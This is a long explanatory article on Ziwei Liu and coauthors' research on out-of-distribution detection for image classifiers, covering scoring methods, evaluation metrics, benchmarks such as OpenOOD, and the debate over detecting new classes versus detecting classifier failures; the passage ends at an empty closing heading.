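# Ziwei Liu on out-of-distribution detection and the reliability of vision systems

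## Ziwei Liu and the problem of unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the branch of machine learning concerned with inputs unlike those a model learned from. It is usually studied in image classification, where a model learns from labeled pictures to sort new ones into a fixed list of classes. A detector decides whether a new picture belongs to any of those classes. Ziwei Liu, a computer vision researcher at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, has published on the problem with various coauthors since 2021. They argue that a vision system deserves trust only if it recognizes unfamiliar inputs and declines to classify them.

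### A fixed list of answers

Suppose a user uploads a selfie to a classifier trained on photographs of food. The classifier has outputs for pizza, sushi and other foods but none for "not food", so it will label the selfie as whichever food has the largest output. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give this example in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field with Liu as its last author. They argue that a well-trained food classifier should reject the selfie.

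The wrong answer often comes with high confidence because of how a neural network calculates confidence. The network computes a raw score for each class. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the outputs are positive and add up to 1. They look like probabilities, but they only divide a fixed total among the listed classes, and the exponential turns a small lead in raw score into a large lead in percentage. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. On average, the classifier gave its chosen digit a probability of 91%.

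Ordinary training does nothing to discourage this, because it relies on the closed-world assumption that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training data. A test set held back from the training collection automatically satisfies this assumption, so a classifier can do very well on it and still fail on the selfie. Real use happens in an open world, where inputs of unknown kinds can arrive. Data from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID), and data from any other distribution are called OOD.

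An input can differ from the training data in its content, which is called semantic shift, or in its appearance, which is called covariate shift. The selfie is a case of semantic shift, since a face belongs to no class on the list. A blurry photograph of a dog is a case of covariate shift if the classifier learned dogs from sharp photographs. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to explain that such an image remains in-distribution, because the right answer is still "dog". If X is the image and Y is its label, covariate shift changes the distribution P(X) but leaves the set of labels alone. Semantic shift changes P(Y), and P(X) along with it, because pictures of new things look different.

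The classifier should still label the blurry dog correctly, an ability researchers call OOD generalization or robustness. It should decline to label the selfie, which is the task of OOD detection. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) connects OOD detection with reliability. The terminology is confusing because blurry dogs are OOD in "OOD generalization" but in-distribution (ID) in OOD detection. Liu and coauthors mostly reserve "OOD" for semantic shift.

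Some unfamiliar classes are also much harder to detect than others. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. For a classifier trained on it, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, as near-OOD, and handwritten digits or close-ups of textures as far-OOD, a division based on the content of the pictures. ImageNet is far larger, and its thousand classes are too varied for content to give a clear dividing line. The researchers instead group its test sets by how well existing detectors do on them, so "near" on ImageNet means little more than that the detectors of 2023 did poorly on a set.

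### Scores and thresholds

In the formulation of Zhang and colleagues, a detector computes a score S(x) for each input x, with higher scores for less familiar inputs. It rejects the input if S(x) is at least a threshold λ and otherwise lets the classifier's answer through. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) would pass the decision on a rejected image to a human. No formula determines where to set λ. Lowering it makes the detector reject more selfies, but also more images of food.

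The simplest score uses numbers that the classifier already produces. Hendrycks and Gimpel noticed that the largest softmax output, though often too high to believe, tends to be lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones that the classifier gets right. They proposed it as a detector under the name maximum softmax probability. Turned into a measure of unfamiliarity, it is

S(x) = 1 − max p(k | x),

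where p(k | x) is the softmax output for class k and the maximum runs over all the classes. The method needs no retraining and no examples of unfamiliar images. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the 2016 paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection", and describes its method as a baseline that was still not trivial to beat five years later.

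In an example with invented numbers, a classifier has three classes: pizza, sushi and salad. The detector's threshold is 0.10, so it accepts only images whose top class has a probability above 90%.

| Image | Raw scores (pizza, sushi, salad) | Softmax outputs | S(x) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad, clear photo | 0, 0, 4.5 | 1%, 1%, 98% | 0.02 | accept as salad |
| Pizza, clear photo | 4, 0, 0 | 96%, 2%, 2% | 0.04 | accept as pizza |
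| Sushi, dim photo | 0, 2, 1 | 9%, 67%, 24% | 0.33 | reject |
| Selfie, plain wall | 1, 0, 0 | 58%, 21%, 21% | 0.42 | reject |
| Selfie, red and yellow poster | 3.5, 0, 0 | 94%, 3%, 3% | 0.06 | accept as pizza |

For the pizza, e to the power 4 is about 54.6 and e to the power 0 is 1, so the top output is 54.6 divided by 56.6, or 96%. The selfie against a plain wall gives no class much of a lead, so the detector stops it. In the selfie in front of the poster, something in the colors raises the raw score for pizza, and the detector accepts the user's face as a pizza at 94%. It also rejects a picture of sushi that it should accept, because the light was poor. Moving the threshold cannot fix both errors, because any λ that stops the second selfie also stops the sushi. Fixing both would require a different score, one that ranks the sushi as more familiar than the selfie.

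### Measuring a detector

Zhang and colleagues give detection a formal objective, which they call open space risk. It is the share of accepted inputs that are unfamiliar, with the ID and OOD distributions weighted equally. A detector could bring this risk close to zero without being useful, by accepting only a few of the clearest food photographs and rejecting the rest. Researchers therefore report measures that also account for the familiar inputs a detector rejects.

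The most common of these is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold moves. Equivalently, AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen OOD image as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen ID image. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The table has two selfies and three food photographs, so there are six pairs to compare. The plain-wall selfie outranks all three food photographs and the poster selfie outranks two of them, so the AUROC is five out of six, or 83%.

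Because AUROC measures only ranking, it can be high even when the confidence scores are unreasonable. Hendrycks and Gimpel's noise images received an average confidence of 91%, yet the AUROC against genuine digits was 90% because the digits mostly scored higher. The same classifier had more trouble separating digits from printed letters, with an AUROC of 85%. A CIFAR-10 classifier separated CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. These results came from small networks on fairly easy tests and are best read as the field's starting point.

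A deployed system has to run at one threshold. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, measures performance with λ set so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector also accepts, so lower is better. With only three food photographs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all three, so λ has to rise above 0.33. The detector then rejects the plain-wall selfie but accepts the poster selfie, so FPR95 is 50%.

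That definition treats ID as the "positive" class, but some papers treat OOD as positive instead. The threshold then goes where the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR95 becomes the share of *familiar* inputs it wrongly flags. In the table, catching both selfies means wrongly flagging one of the three food photographs, so the same detector now has an FPR95 of 33%. Liu's own publications use both conventions. Yang and colleagues counted ID as positive in the first OpenOOD, and Zhang and colleagues counted OOD as positive in version 1.5. Anyone comparing FPR95 across papers therefore has to check which convention each one uses. AUROC doesn't depend on the convention because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

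Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If 100 of 10,000 uploads are not food, a detector with an FPR95 of 50% by the first definition lets 50 of them through. It sends the other 50 to a human reviewer, along with 495 food photographs (5% of 9,900), so about nine in ten of the images reviewed are food. Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, partly because it is affected by such imbalances.

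### Liu and his coauthors

Liu is an associate professor in NTU's College of Computing and Data Science and a member of its vision laboratory, MMLab@NTU. He earned his doctorate at the Chinese University of Hong Kong from 2013 to 2017 and held research posts there and at the University of California, Berkeley. His website lists his interests as computer vision, machine learning and computer graphics, and OOD detection is a small part of his work. He won a national prize in Singapore in 2025. The citation, *Young Scientist Award 2025* (President's Science and Technology Awards, 2025), praises his work on generative AI and mixed reality and does not mention OOD detection. His interest in unfamiliar classes predates 2021. In *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2019) studied recognition where a few classes are common, many are rare and some are missing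 from training altogether. Their system represented each image as a vector (a list of numbers) and used the vector's length as a sign of how familiar the image was.

The main papers on OOD detection followed over about three years:

- **August 2021.** Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, re-sorted standard test images by what they show instead of by the dataset they came from.
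- **October 2021.** Yang and colleagues released their survey, which places OOD detection and four neighboring problems, such as anomaly detection, in a single framework.
- **April 2022.** Yang and colleagues introduced full-spectrum detection, which tests for semantic shift while requiring tolerance of covariate shift.
- **October 2022.** Yang and colleagues published OpenOOD, a shared code base with 35 methods and nine benchmarks.
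- **2023.** Zhang and colleagues extended it to ImageNet and to large pretrained models in version 1.5.
- **July 2024.** Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, carried the survey over to models trained on images and text together. The journal version by Miyai and colleagues came out in 2025.

Liu wrote all six papers with others. Jingkang Yang, his doctoral student at NTU, is first author of the four papers from 2021 and 2022 and second author of the other two. Kaiyang Zhou, also at NTU in those years, worked on the 2021 survey, full-spectrum detection and the first OpenOOD. Yixuan Li of the University of Wisconsin–Madison is a coauthor of both surveys and both versions of OpenOOD. Jingyang Zhang of Duke University led OpenOOD version 1.5, and Atsuyuki Miyai of the University of Tokyo led the 2024 survey.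 Liu is listed last on the first four papers, which in this field usually marks the senior researcher. He is tenth of twelve authors on version 1.5 and eleventh of thirteen on the 2024 survey. Attributing a position to "Liu and coauthors" is therefore fair, though more so for the earlier papers.

His own research has since moved mostly to other topics. In 2025 he gave invited talks at workshops on efficient image generation and human motion generation, and helped organize a tutorial on video generation and world models, which simulate an environment. The 2026 papers of his that MMLab@NTU features cover robots that handle moving objects, 3D objects for physical simulation, relighting of video and the design of vision-language models, but not OOD detection.

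## The case for refusing unfamiliar inputs

Liu and coauthors give their fullest statement of the argument in the 2021 survey. Yang and colleagues make it there in a few sentences, which come down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A classifier in use will meet inputs that break the closed-world assumption, including pictures of things that belong to none of its classes.
2. Every answer it can give to such a picture is wrong.
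3. It gives one of those answers anyway, often with high confidence, so the user gets no warning.
4. A trustworthy system must therefore detect these pictures and either reject them or hand them to a person.

If a picture shows something outside a classifier's list of classes, every answer on the list is wrong by definition. More training on the same classes cannot change this, though it might help a food classifier recognize sushi in a dim photograph. Classifiers often but not always give high confidence to their answers for unfamiliar pictures, and how often such pictures arrive depends on the setting. A public food app will receive selfies, but a camera above an assembly line records little except one product, and Yang and colleagues accept that such a system's world is only partly open.

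The conclusion also assumes, though the survey doesn't say so, that refusing does less harm than answering wrongly. This is obvious for the food app but less so for the survey's other example, a self-driving car. According to the abstract, the car should alert the driver and hand over control when it detects something it never saw in training and "cannot make a safe decision". The introduction omits the second condition, so the car must hand over control whenever it detects an unusual scene or object. Suppose a car meets its first horse-drawn cart and could safely stop behind it. The abstract's wording would allow it to stop, while the introduction's would require it to hand control to a driver who may not be paying attention. Yang and colleagues kept the abstract's wording in the journal version of December 2024.

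The survey traces the idea of letting a classifier decline to answer to work from 1970. Liu's interest in it started with a milder demand in 2019, when Liu and colleagues wrote that a practical recognition system must "acknowledge novelty upon a never seen instance". A system can acknowledge novelty without refusing to answer. According to the survey, researchers in the neighboring field of novelty detection treat unfamiliar inputs as material from which a model can later learn new classes.

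### Robustness, reliability and what a model is for

In the first OpenOOD paper, Yang and colleagues associate robustness with OOD generalization and reliability with OOD detection. A model can have either quality without the other. A food classifier that recognizes pizza in any light but also labels a selfie as pizza is robust but unreliable. A classifier that rejects the selfie but also every dim photo of pizza is reliable in this narrow sense, but not robust.

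To mark the boundary between the two jobs, the survey borrows a definition from a 2019 paper by Pleiss and colleagues: OOD inputs are those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". "Cannot" covers the selfie. "Does not want to" refers to a decision by the developers, who may prefer a refusal even where the right answer is on the list. Yang and colleagues give three kinds of application in which that is reasonable:

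- game-playing systems trained by trial and error, which their developers never meant to work in another environment;
- high-risk tasks such as classifying medical images;
- uses that involve sensitive private data.

In these cases any change in the input distribution P(X) is grounds for refusal, even if the set of labels stays the same. Whether an input is OOD therefore depends on both the image and what the model is for.

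For ordinary image classification, Yang and colleagues hold that a model should refuse an image only when its content is new. They acknowledge that some researchers also try to detect covariate shift, because it often lowers accuracy sharply, but they call this work controversial because it conflicts with the aim of OOD generalization. They argue that anyone who wants to reject images for their appearance should first describe a realistic situation that calls for it.

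The same division appears in *Sensing, Understanding, and Synthesizing Humans in an Open World*, an undated set of slides from a talk that Liu gave alone. Liu describes a driving system that learns in simulation and then meets rain, snow and clouds, followed by overcast skies that it never saw in training. The goal is for the system to adapt and keep driving when the weather changes how the road looks. If a new kind of object appears on the road, then under the survey's approach, the car would instead call for help.

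### Dogs from two collections

Researchers usually ignored this distinction in their tests, taking one collection of images as familiar and treating every other collection as unfamiliar. In the semantic-coherence paper of August 2021, Yang and colleagues showed the problem with this. A popular test used CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, as the unfamiliar one. CIFAR-10 has a class for dogs, and Tiny-ImageNet contains golden retrievers, Chihuahuas and four other breeds. To get a perfect score, a detector had to accept the CIFAR-10 dogs and reject the Tiny-ImageNet dogs, although both are ordinary photographs of dogs.

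Yang and colleagues re-sorted the test images by content. They first moved whole classes, such as the dog breeds, to the familiar side, then searched the remaining classes by hand for pictures that happened to show a familiar object. They estimate that about 15% of Tiny-ImageNet's test images share a class with CIFAR-10, though their re-sorting moved 1,207 of 10,000, or 12%. They moved 2,502 when the familiar collection was CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

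Three leading detectors that had looked almost perfect did much worse on the re-sorted images. ODIN adjusts the softmax outputs and slightly alters the input image. The energy score uses the combined size of the raw class scores, which softmax discards when it divides by the total. MCD compares the outputs of two classifiers trained to disagree on unfamiliar images.

| Detector | FPR95, sorted by collection | FPR95, sorted by content | AUROC, sorted by collection | AUROC, sorted by content |
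|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.46% | 55.0% | 99.8% | 88.8% |
| Energy score | 1.56% | 50.6% | 99.5% | 90.4% |
| MCD | 0.01% | 68.6% | 99.9% | 88.9% |

These figures treat familiar images as the positive class. A rough calculation shows why FPR95 rose so far. After the re-sorting there are 11,207 familiar images, and a detector must accept 95% of them, or 10,647. A hypothetical detector that separates the two collections perfectly, but cannot tell familiar from unfamiliar images within Tiny-ImageNet, would accept all 10,000 images from CIFAR-10. It would then have to accept 647 of the 1,207 familiar images from Tiny-ImageNet, or 54%. Because it cannot tell them apart, it would also accept about 54% of the unfamiliar images, which is close to the results for ODIN and the energy score. Its AUROC would be about 95%, but the measured values are lower, so the two tests probably differed in some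 other way too.

The paper also proposes a remedy, unsupervised dual grouping, which uses extra unlabeled pictures like those a web crawler might collect. The method groups all training images by similarity. If more than 80% of a group consists of labeled images from one class, the unlabeled images in it join that class. For the remaining unlabeled images, the network learns to spread its probability evenly over the classes. Averaged over six test collections, FPR95 with CIFAR-10 was 36%, compared with 50% for the best alternative. With CIFAR-100 it was still 75%. The unlabeled pictures came from the training set of Tiny-ImageNet, which was also one of the six test collections, and this probably helped. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.9%, down from 94.9% with ordinary training, although according to the survey OOD detection should not harm classification.

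Researchers still use these benchmarks. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, improve on the grouping method by discarding unlabeled images that the model cannot sort confidently. They warn that a detector trained on a second collection of images can still learn superficial differences between collections, and then perform poorly on images from a third.

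### Subtracting style from familiarity

The 2021 benchmarks used photographs whose differences in style were small enough to ignore. In the full-spectrum paper of April 2022, Yang and colleagues required detectors to accept familiar classes even when their appearance had changed greatly. Their tests contain four groups of images: familiar classes in the training style, familiar classes in new styles, new content in a style like that of the training data (which they call near-OOD), and new content in a very different style (far-OOD).

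They also proposed a score, SEM, meant to respond to content alone. Let x stand for the features of an image, the numbers a neural network computes from it. Some of that information concerns content, written x_s, and the rest concerns style, written x_n. The ideal score would be log p(x_s), which is high when the content resembles that of the training images. Nobody knows how to extract x_s cleanly. SEM gets around this by assuming that content and style are independent, so that

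p(x) = p(x_s) p(x_n).

Dividing both sides by p(x_n) and taking logarithms gives

SEM(x) = log p(x_s) = log p(x) − log p(x_n).

Yang and colleagues estimate both terms on the right from training images. For p(x), they use the network's last layer, where content and style are mixed. For p(x_n), they use the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the first layer, which mostly reflect properties such as color and texture. They fit a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell curves, to each set of numbers.

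Suppose a network has learned to recognize white handwritten digits on a black background, and the detector accepts any image with a SEM score above −5. A higher SEM score means a more familiar image, which is the reverse of how S(x) works in the food example. The numbers are invented.

| Image | log p(x) | log p(x_n) | SEM | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 7, white on black | −5 | −3 | −2 | accept |
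| 7 on a house, in color | −14 | −12 | −2 | accept |
| Letter A, white on black | −12 | −3 | −9 | reject |

The house number, a 7, is a familiar class in a new style. Its log p(x) is very low, almost entirely because of the style, and the subtraction removes that effect. The letter, an A, is a new class in a familiar style, so the subtraction removes little and its score stays low. A detector that used log p(x) alone would rank the A as more familiar than the 7, so no threshold could accept the 7 and reject the A.

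Independence is a strong assumption because it means that a picture's style gives no clue to its content, yet photographs of ships tend to be blue and those of frogs tend to be green. The subtraction also works only if the style measured in the first layer matches the style mixed into the last layer, but the two estimates come from separately fitted models.

### Digits, letters and a benchmark that did not test meaning

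The main experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for training. The unfamiliar images included notMNIST, a collection of letters in a very similar style. On the old benchmark, the only familiar test images were 10,000 more MNIST digits. Yang and colleagues added 26,032 photographs of street numbers and 9,298 digits from another handwritten collection, so more than three quarters of the familiar test images had a new style.

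| Score | AUROC on notMNIST, old benchmark | AUROC on notMNIST, restyled digits included |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.77% | 32.54% |
| Energy score | 99.67% | 25.49% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 88.44% | 79.10% |
| SEM | 99.50% | 96.74% |

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. The energy score's AUROC fell from almost perfect to 25%, well below the 50% expected by chance. In about three out of four pairs of a letter and a digit, theletter was scored as more familiar.

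Yang and colleagues then tested a detector that used only the style term, p(x_n), on the old benchmark. It reached an AUROC of 99.79% on the letters, higher than any detector in the table, and 99.94% on pictures of clothing. A detector could therefore pass the old benchmark without any information about what the images showed. The energy score's collapse once the digits changed style is good evidence that it relied on style, though the style-only detector's results alone do not prove this.

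Liu draws the same lesson in *Rethinking Generalization in Vision Models*, a set of slides under his own name that is undated but cites papers from 2022. He calls the classic benchmark saturated, writes that OOD detection "should focus on semantic anomalies", and sketches a version of the full-spectrum test for ImageNet. Both talks present joint research, and the argument that trust requires refusal appears most fully in the joint papers.

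The experiment supports the criticism of the old benchmark more strongly than it supports SEM. When Yang and colleagues dropped the subtraction and scored images by log p(x) alone, the average AUROC on the two near-OOD collections was 87.28%, compared with 88.47% for the full method. Most of SEM's lead over the energy score therefore came from fitting a density to the last layer. The subtraction helped more on far-OOD images, where it raised the average from 60.80% to 69.73%.

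Even so, 69.73% is poor for photographs of objects and scenes, which are so unlike digits. Yang and colleagues explain that older detectors do well on far-OOD images because they use changes in style, which SEM is designed to ignore. On the old benchmark, SEM accepted 54% of CIFAR-10 photographs as digits, while the energy score accepted 0.2%. The formula can even give an image a higher score because its style is strange. If a photograph of a forest has a log p(x_n) of −30 and a log p(x) of −31, its SEM score is −1, higher than that of any image in the invented example.

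With CIFAR-10 as the training data, SEM had a small advantage on near-OOD images, with an average AUROC of 75.73% against 72.50% for the Mahalanobis score. Yang and colleagues suggest that complex photographs already make a network learn more about content, which leaves less style to remove. At the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, SEM also accepted 99.7% of MNIST digits, although CIFAR-10 contains only animals and vehicles.

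### X-rays from another hospital

To show the idea's practical value, Yang and colleagues built a third test around diagnosing COVID-19. They trained a classifier on 4,944 chest X-rays from an image bank in the Valencia region of Spain, about half of them showing the disease. The familiar images in a new style were 375 chest X-rays from two other sources, one of them Hannover Medical School in Germany. The near-OOD images were CT scans of COVID-19 patients and X-rays of bones, and the far-OOD images were digits, textures and everyday photographs.

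SEM did very well on the medical images, with an average AUROC of 97.24%, against 79.96% for the Mahalanobis score and 45.47% for the energy score. Its average on the far-OOD images was 81.72%, slightly below the Mahalanobis score, and on CIFAR-10 photographs it was 52.50%, barely above chance. The detector could tell a chest X-ray from a CT scan, but could hardly tell one from an everyday photograph. A hospital could catch such photographs with a simple additional check on style, provided the check was loose enough to accept X-rays from other machines.

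The test also conflicts with the survey, in which Yang and colleagues write that developers expect medical classifiers to be very conservative and to classify only images that come exactly from the training distribution. By that standard, a detector should reject the X-rays from Hannover, but the full-spectrum benchmark counts that rejection as an error. Yang, Zhou and Liu co-wrote both papers, and the version of the survey revised in July 2022, three months after the full-spectrum paper, still includes the exception for medicine.

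The phrase "does not want to generalize" lets developers accept images from other hospitals if they have tested the classifier on them, or refuse those images if they have not. Refusing images from every new hospital would make the tool useless outside the place that supplied its training data. Accepting every chest X-ray could expose patients to errors caused by a different machine or patient population. To choose between these policies, a hospital needs to know how accurate the classifier is on the new images, not just whether their content is familiar. The benchmark's detection scores do not measure this accuracy. They count an X-ray from Hannover as a success if the detector ranks it as familiar, even if the classifier gets the diagnosis wrong.

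## Whether to detect unfamiliar classes or likely errors

A wrong diagnosis harms a patient whether or not the X-ray looked familiar. Several research groups have therefore proposed that a monitor should flag a classifier's likely errors, whether the image shows a new class, a familiar object in poor light, or something ordinary that is hard to classify. This task is usually called failure detection.

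### A monitor for wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, put the objection formally. They define the scope of a classifier f as the set of inputs that it labels correctly:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the true label. Their ideal monitor accepts every input in this set and rejects every other. An ideal OOD detector accepts whatever comes from the training distribution. It can therefore throw away correct answers to unusual images and let through wrong answers to ordinary ones.

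They also argue that nobody can say where the training distribution ends. One of their networks labels 94% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. As they brighten the images in three steps, its accuracy falls to 80%, 55% and 38%, with no obvious point where the images become OOD. Liu and coauthors' rule settles the question, since an overexposed truck is still a truck and the detector should accept it. But at the brightest setting, a detector that followed the rule perfectly would accept every image, including the 62% that the network mislabels.

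Guérin and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating a perfect OOD detector, using the known origin of each image, on 27 test sets and two networks. In the 18 experiments with new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors, missing all those on familiar images. It did worse on altered images, where it also rejected many correct answers.

The 93% depends heavily on how many unfamiliar images the tests contain. If u is the share of unfamiliar inputs and e is the classifier's error rate on familiar ones, a perfect new-class detector catches this fraction of all errors:

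u / (u + (1 − u)e).

With e at 5%, the result is 95% when half the inputs are unfamiliar, but only 17% when 1% are. The objection is therefore much stronger than the published experiments suggest where new classes are rare.

Researchers who build monitors for safety-critical systems have taken up the goal of detecting likely errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set a monitor's threshold, defines a good monitor as one that rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, wherever the inputs come from. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with camera-based aircraft landing, describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for detecting a model's errors.

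Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, apply the same idea to covariate shift. They label each test image +1 if the deployed classifier gets it right and −1 if it doesn't, so a monitor may have to accept a sketch of a dog for one classifier and reject it for another. Full-spectrum detection is the special case in which the classifier labels every restyled image correctly. Rejecting all restyled images would suit a classifier that labels every one wrongly, but real classifiers get some right and some wrong.

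In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object that most papers on OOD detection say they aim to prevent classifier failures, but measure how well a detector separates two collections of images. They recommend measuring the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds. Suppose a classifier labels four images and gets one wrong. If the wrong answer has the third-highest confidence, the error rates after accepting one, two, three and four images are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 15%. If the wrong answer has the lowest confidence, the average is 6%. A more accurate classifier also lowers the average, so a method cannot gain by making the classifier worse and its errors easier to spot.

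By this measure, none of the published methods tested beat the softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures. In one comparison, using a network trained on CIFAR-100, the average error rate on unseen members of familiar broad categories was 7.0% with maximum softmax probability and 15.8% with the Mahalanobis distance. On new classes from Tiny-ImageNet, Mahalanobis did better, with 22.2% against 25.5% for softmax. Methods designed for OOD detection did best on new classes very unlike the training data and lost much of their advantage on more similar ones.

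### What Liu and coauthors can answer

The critics accept that a classifier can never be correct on an image from a new class, because the right answer isn't on its list. Guérin and colleagues say this explicitly, and Averly and Chao label every such image −1, meaning it should be rejected. A perfect failure detector would therefore reject everything that a perfect new-class detector rejects, so the disagreement is about familiar classes.

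The critics make two complaints, and full-spectrum testing addresses only one of them. It penalizes a detector for rejecting a blurry photo of a dog that the classifier would have recognized. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues defend this penalty because a person would not call the blurry dog something new, and because rejecting it wastes the classifier's ability to generalize. But the test also penalizes a detector for rejecting a blurry dog that the classifier mistakes for a cat. Only the first reason supports that penalty, since a person would still see a dog but the classifier has failed to generalize.

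New-class detection has a practical advantage for research because its labels stay fixed. A bottle is outside CIFAR-10's classes whichever network is used, while the set of errors changes whenever someone retrains the classifier. Detecting new classes also suits developers looking for classes to add to a model, since misclassified images of a known class, such as dogs, don't help with that.

### Building a common test

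Most of OpenOOD's tests measure how well detectors find new classes, which fits Liu and coauthors' side of this disagreement. OpenOOD began as a response to inconsistent testing in the field. Zhang and colleagues compared the test setups of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of data sets. Some researchers had tuned their detectors on the same unfamiliar images they later used for testing.

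The first version of OpenOOD included 35 methods, but it relied mostly on small images and reported only one training run per method. It also had its own data leak, because some methods train on sample OOD images, and the classes in those samples overlapped with those in the test. A detector could therefore learn in advance what it would have to reject.

OpenOOD version 1.5 covers about 40 methods and keeps the unfamiliar classes used for training, tuning and testing separate. Its designers removed 1,203 Tiny-ImageNet pictures and 1,305 scene photographs whose content overlapped with CIFAR. They trained each method three times, except on ImageNet. The main ImageNet test has 45,000 familiar images. Its near-OOD images are 49,000 pictures from 980 other ImageNet categories and 5,879 that another group selected by hand. The project's public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution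 Detection* (2023), has six benchmarks, two of them full-spectrum.

No method performed best in every case. The table gives AUROC for three detectors that work on a trained classifier, and for one combination. The nearest-neighbor score measures how far an image's features are from those of the closest training images. ASH deletes most of the activity in a late layer of the network before computing a score. AugMix trains the classifier on altered copies of its training images.

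| Detector | Near-OOD, CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD, ImageNet | Far-OOD, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.03% | 76.02% | 85.23% |
| Nearest neighbors | 90.64% | 71.10% | 90.18% |
| ASH | 75.27% | 78.17% | 95.74% |
| ASH, classifier trained with AugMix | – | 82.16% | 96.05% |

ASH was far behind the softmax baseline on CIFAR-10 but ahead of it on ImageNet, while on near-OOD images nearest neighbors beat the baseline on CIFAR-10 and fell behind it on ImageNet. The best near-OOD result on ImageNet was 82.16%, six points above the baseline. About four of those points came from combining ASH with AugMix, which was designed to make classifiers more robust rather than for detection.

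In the full-spectrum version of the test, Zhang and colleagues added images of familiar classes that were corrupted, shown in new artistic styles or taken from a newly collected test set. The near-OOD AUROC of maximum softmax probability fell from 76.02% to 60.79%, and most detectors lost more than ten points. The best result was 69.66%, from AugMix combined with a detector that compares each image with a stored template for its class. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing detectors tend to flag familiar objects whose appearance has changed, which they regard as a fault.

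In the same test, the classifier's accuracy on familiar images fell from 76.18% to 54.35%. A perfect full-spectrum detector would accept all of these images, and the classifier would mislabel 46% of them. Users might therefore have wanted some of the flags that lowered the AUROC.

### New classes without a new style

*ImageNet-OOD* helps to choose between these readings. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) of Princeton University wanted pictures that differed from ImageNet's in content but as little as possible in style. They took candidates from the larger collection to which ImageNet's thousand classes belong, then spent 20 hours choosing classes that nobody could confuse with the familiar ones. They excluded "viola", for example, because ImageNet includes violins. The finished dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

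On this set, newer detectors had almost no advantage over the baseline, maximum softmax probability. Averaged over 13 networks, the baseline separated ImageNet from the new classes with an AUROC of 79.8%, and the best of eight alternatives reached 80.7%. ASH had led the baseline by 5.5 points on an older test set whose pictures came from a different source, but here it was 0.3 points behind. Its earlier lead may have come from differences in how the pictures were collected.

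The researchers then replaced the ordinary ImageNet photographs with images of familiar objects in new styles. The table shows the AUROC for two tasks. In new-class detection, the detector should accept every restyled image. In failure detection, it should accept only the restyled images that the classifier labels correctly, and reject the others along with images of new classes.

| Detector | New-class detection | Failure detection |
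|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 48.0% | 76.1% |
| Energy score | 38.9% | 66.4% |
| ViM | 35.9% | 67.1% |
| ReAct | 35.0% | 47.9% |

ViM combines features with raw class scores, and ReAct caps unusually large features before scoring. All nine detectors in the study were below chance at new-class detection on these images, and also on sketches. The two columns use the same scores and differ only in what counts as a correct decision, so the results may support Zhang and colleagues' complaint less strongly than they appear to. The rise from 48.0% to 76.1% suggests that the classifier mislabeled many of the restyled images that had low softmax confidence.

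That defense works less well for the newer detectors. ReAct remained below chance even at failure detection. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier still recognized it with 98% confidence. ReAct had scored the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of the images of new classes, but it scored the zoomed version as more familiar than only 61% of them. Drops like this cause the needless rejections that full-spectrum testing penalizes.

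The study also shows that a method can improve on one task while getting worse on the other. Max-Logit uses the largest raw class score and skips the softmax function. In the test with ordinary ImageNet photographs, it beat the baseline by 0.7 points at finding new classes but trailed it by 2.8 points at finding failures. It ranked the new classes no lower than the baseline did. Its gain came from giving higher scores to familiar images that the classifier had mislabeled. This helps new-class detection, where those images count as familiar, but makes Max-Logit the worse detector for a user who wants protection from wrong answers.

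### What a classifier never learned

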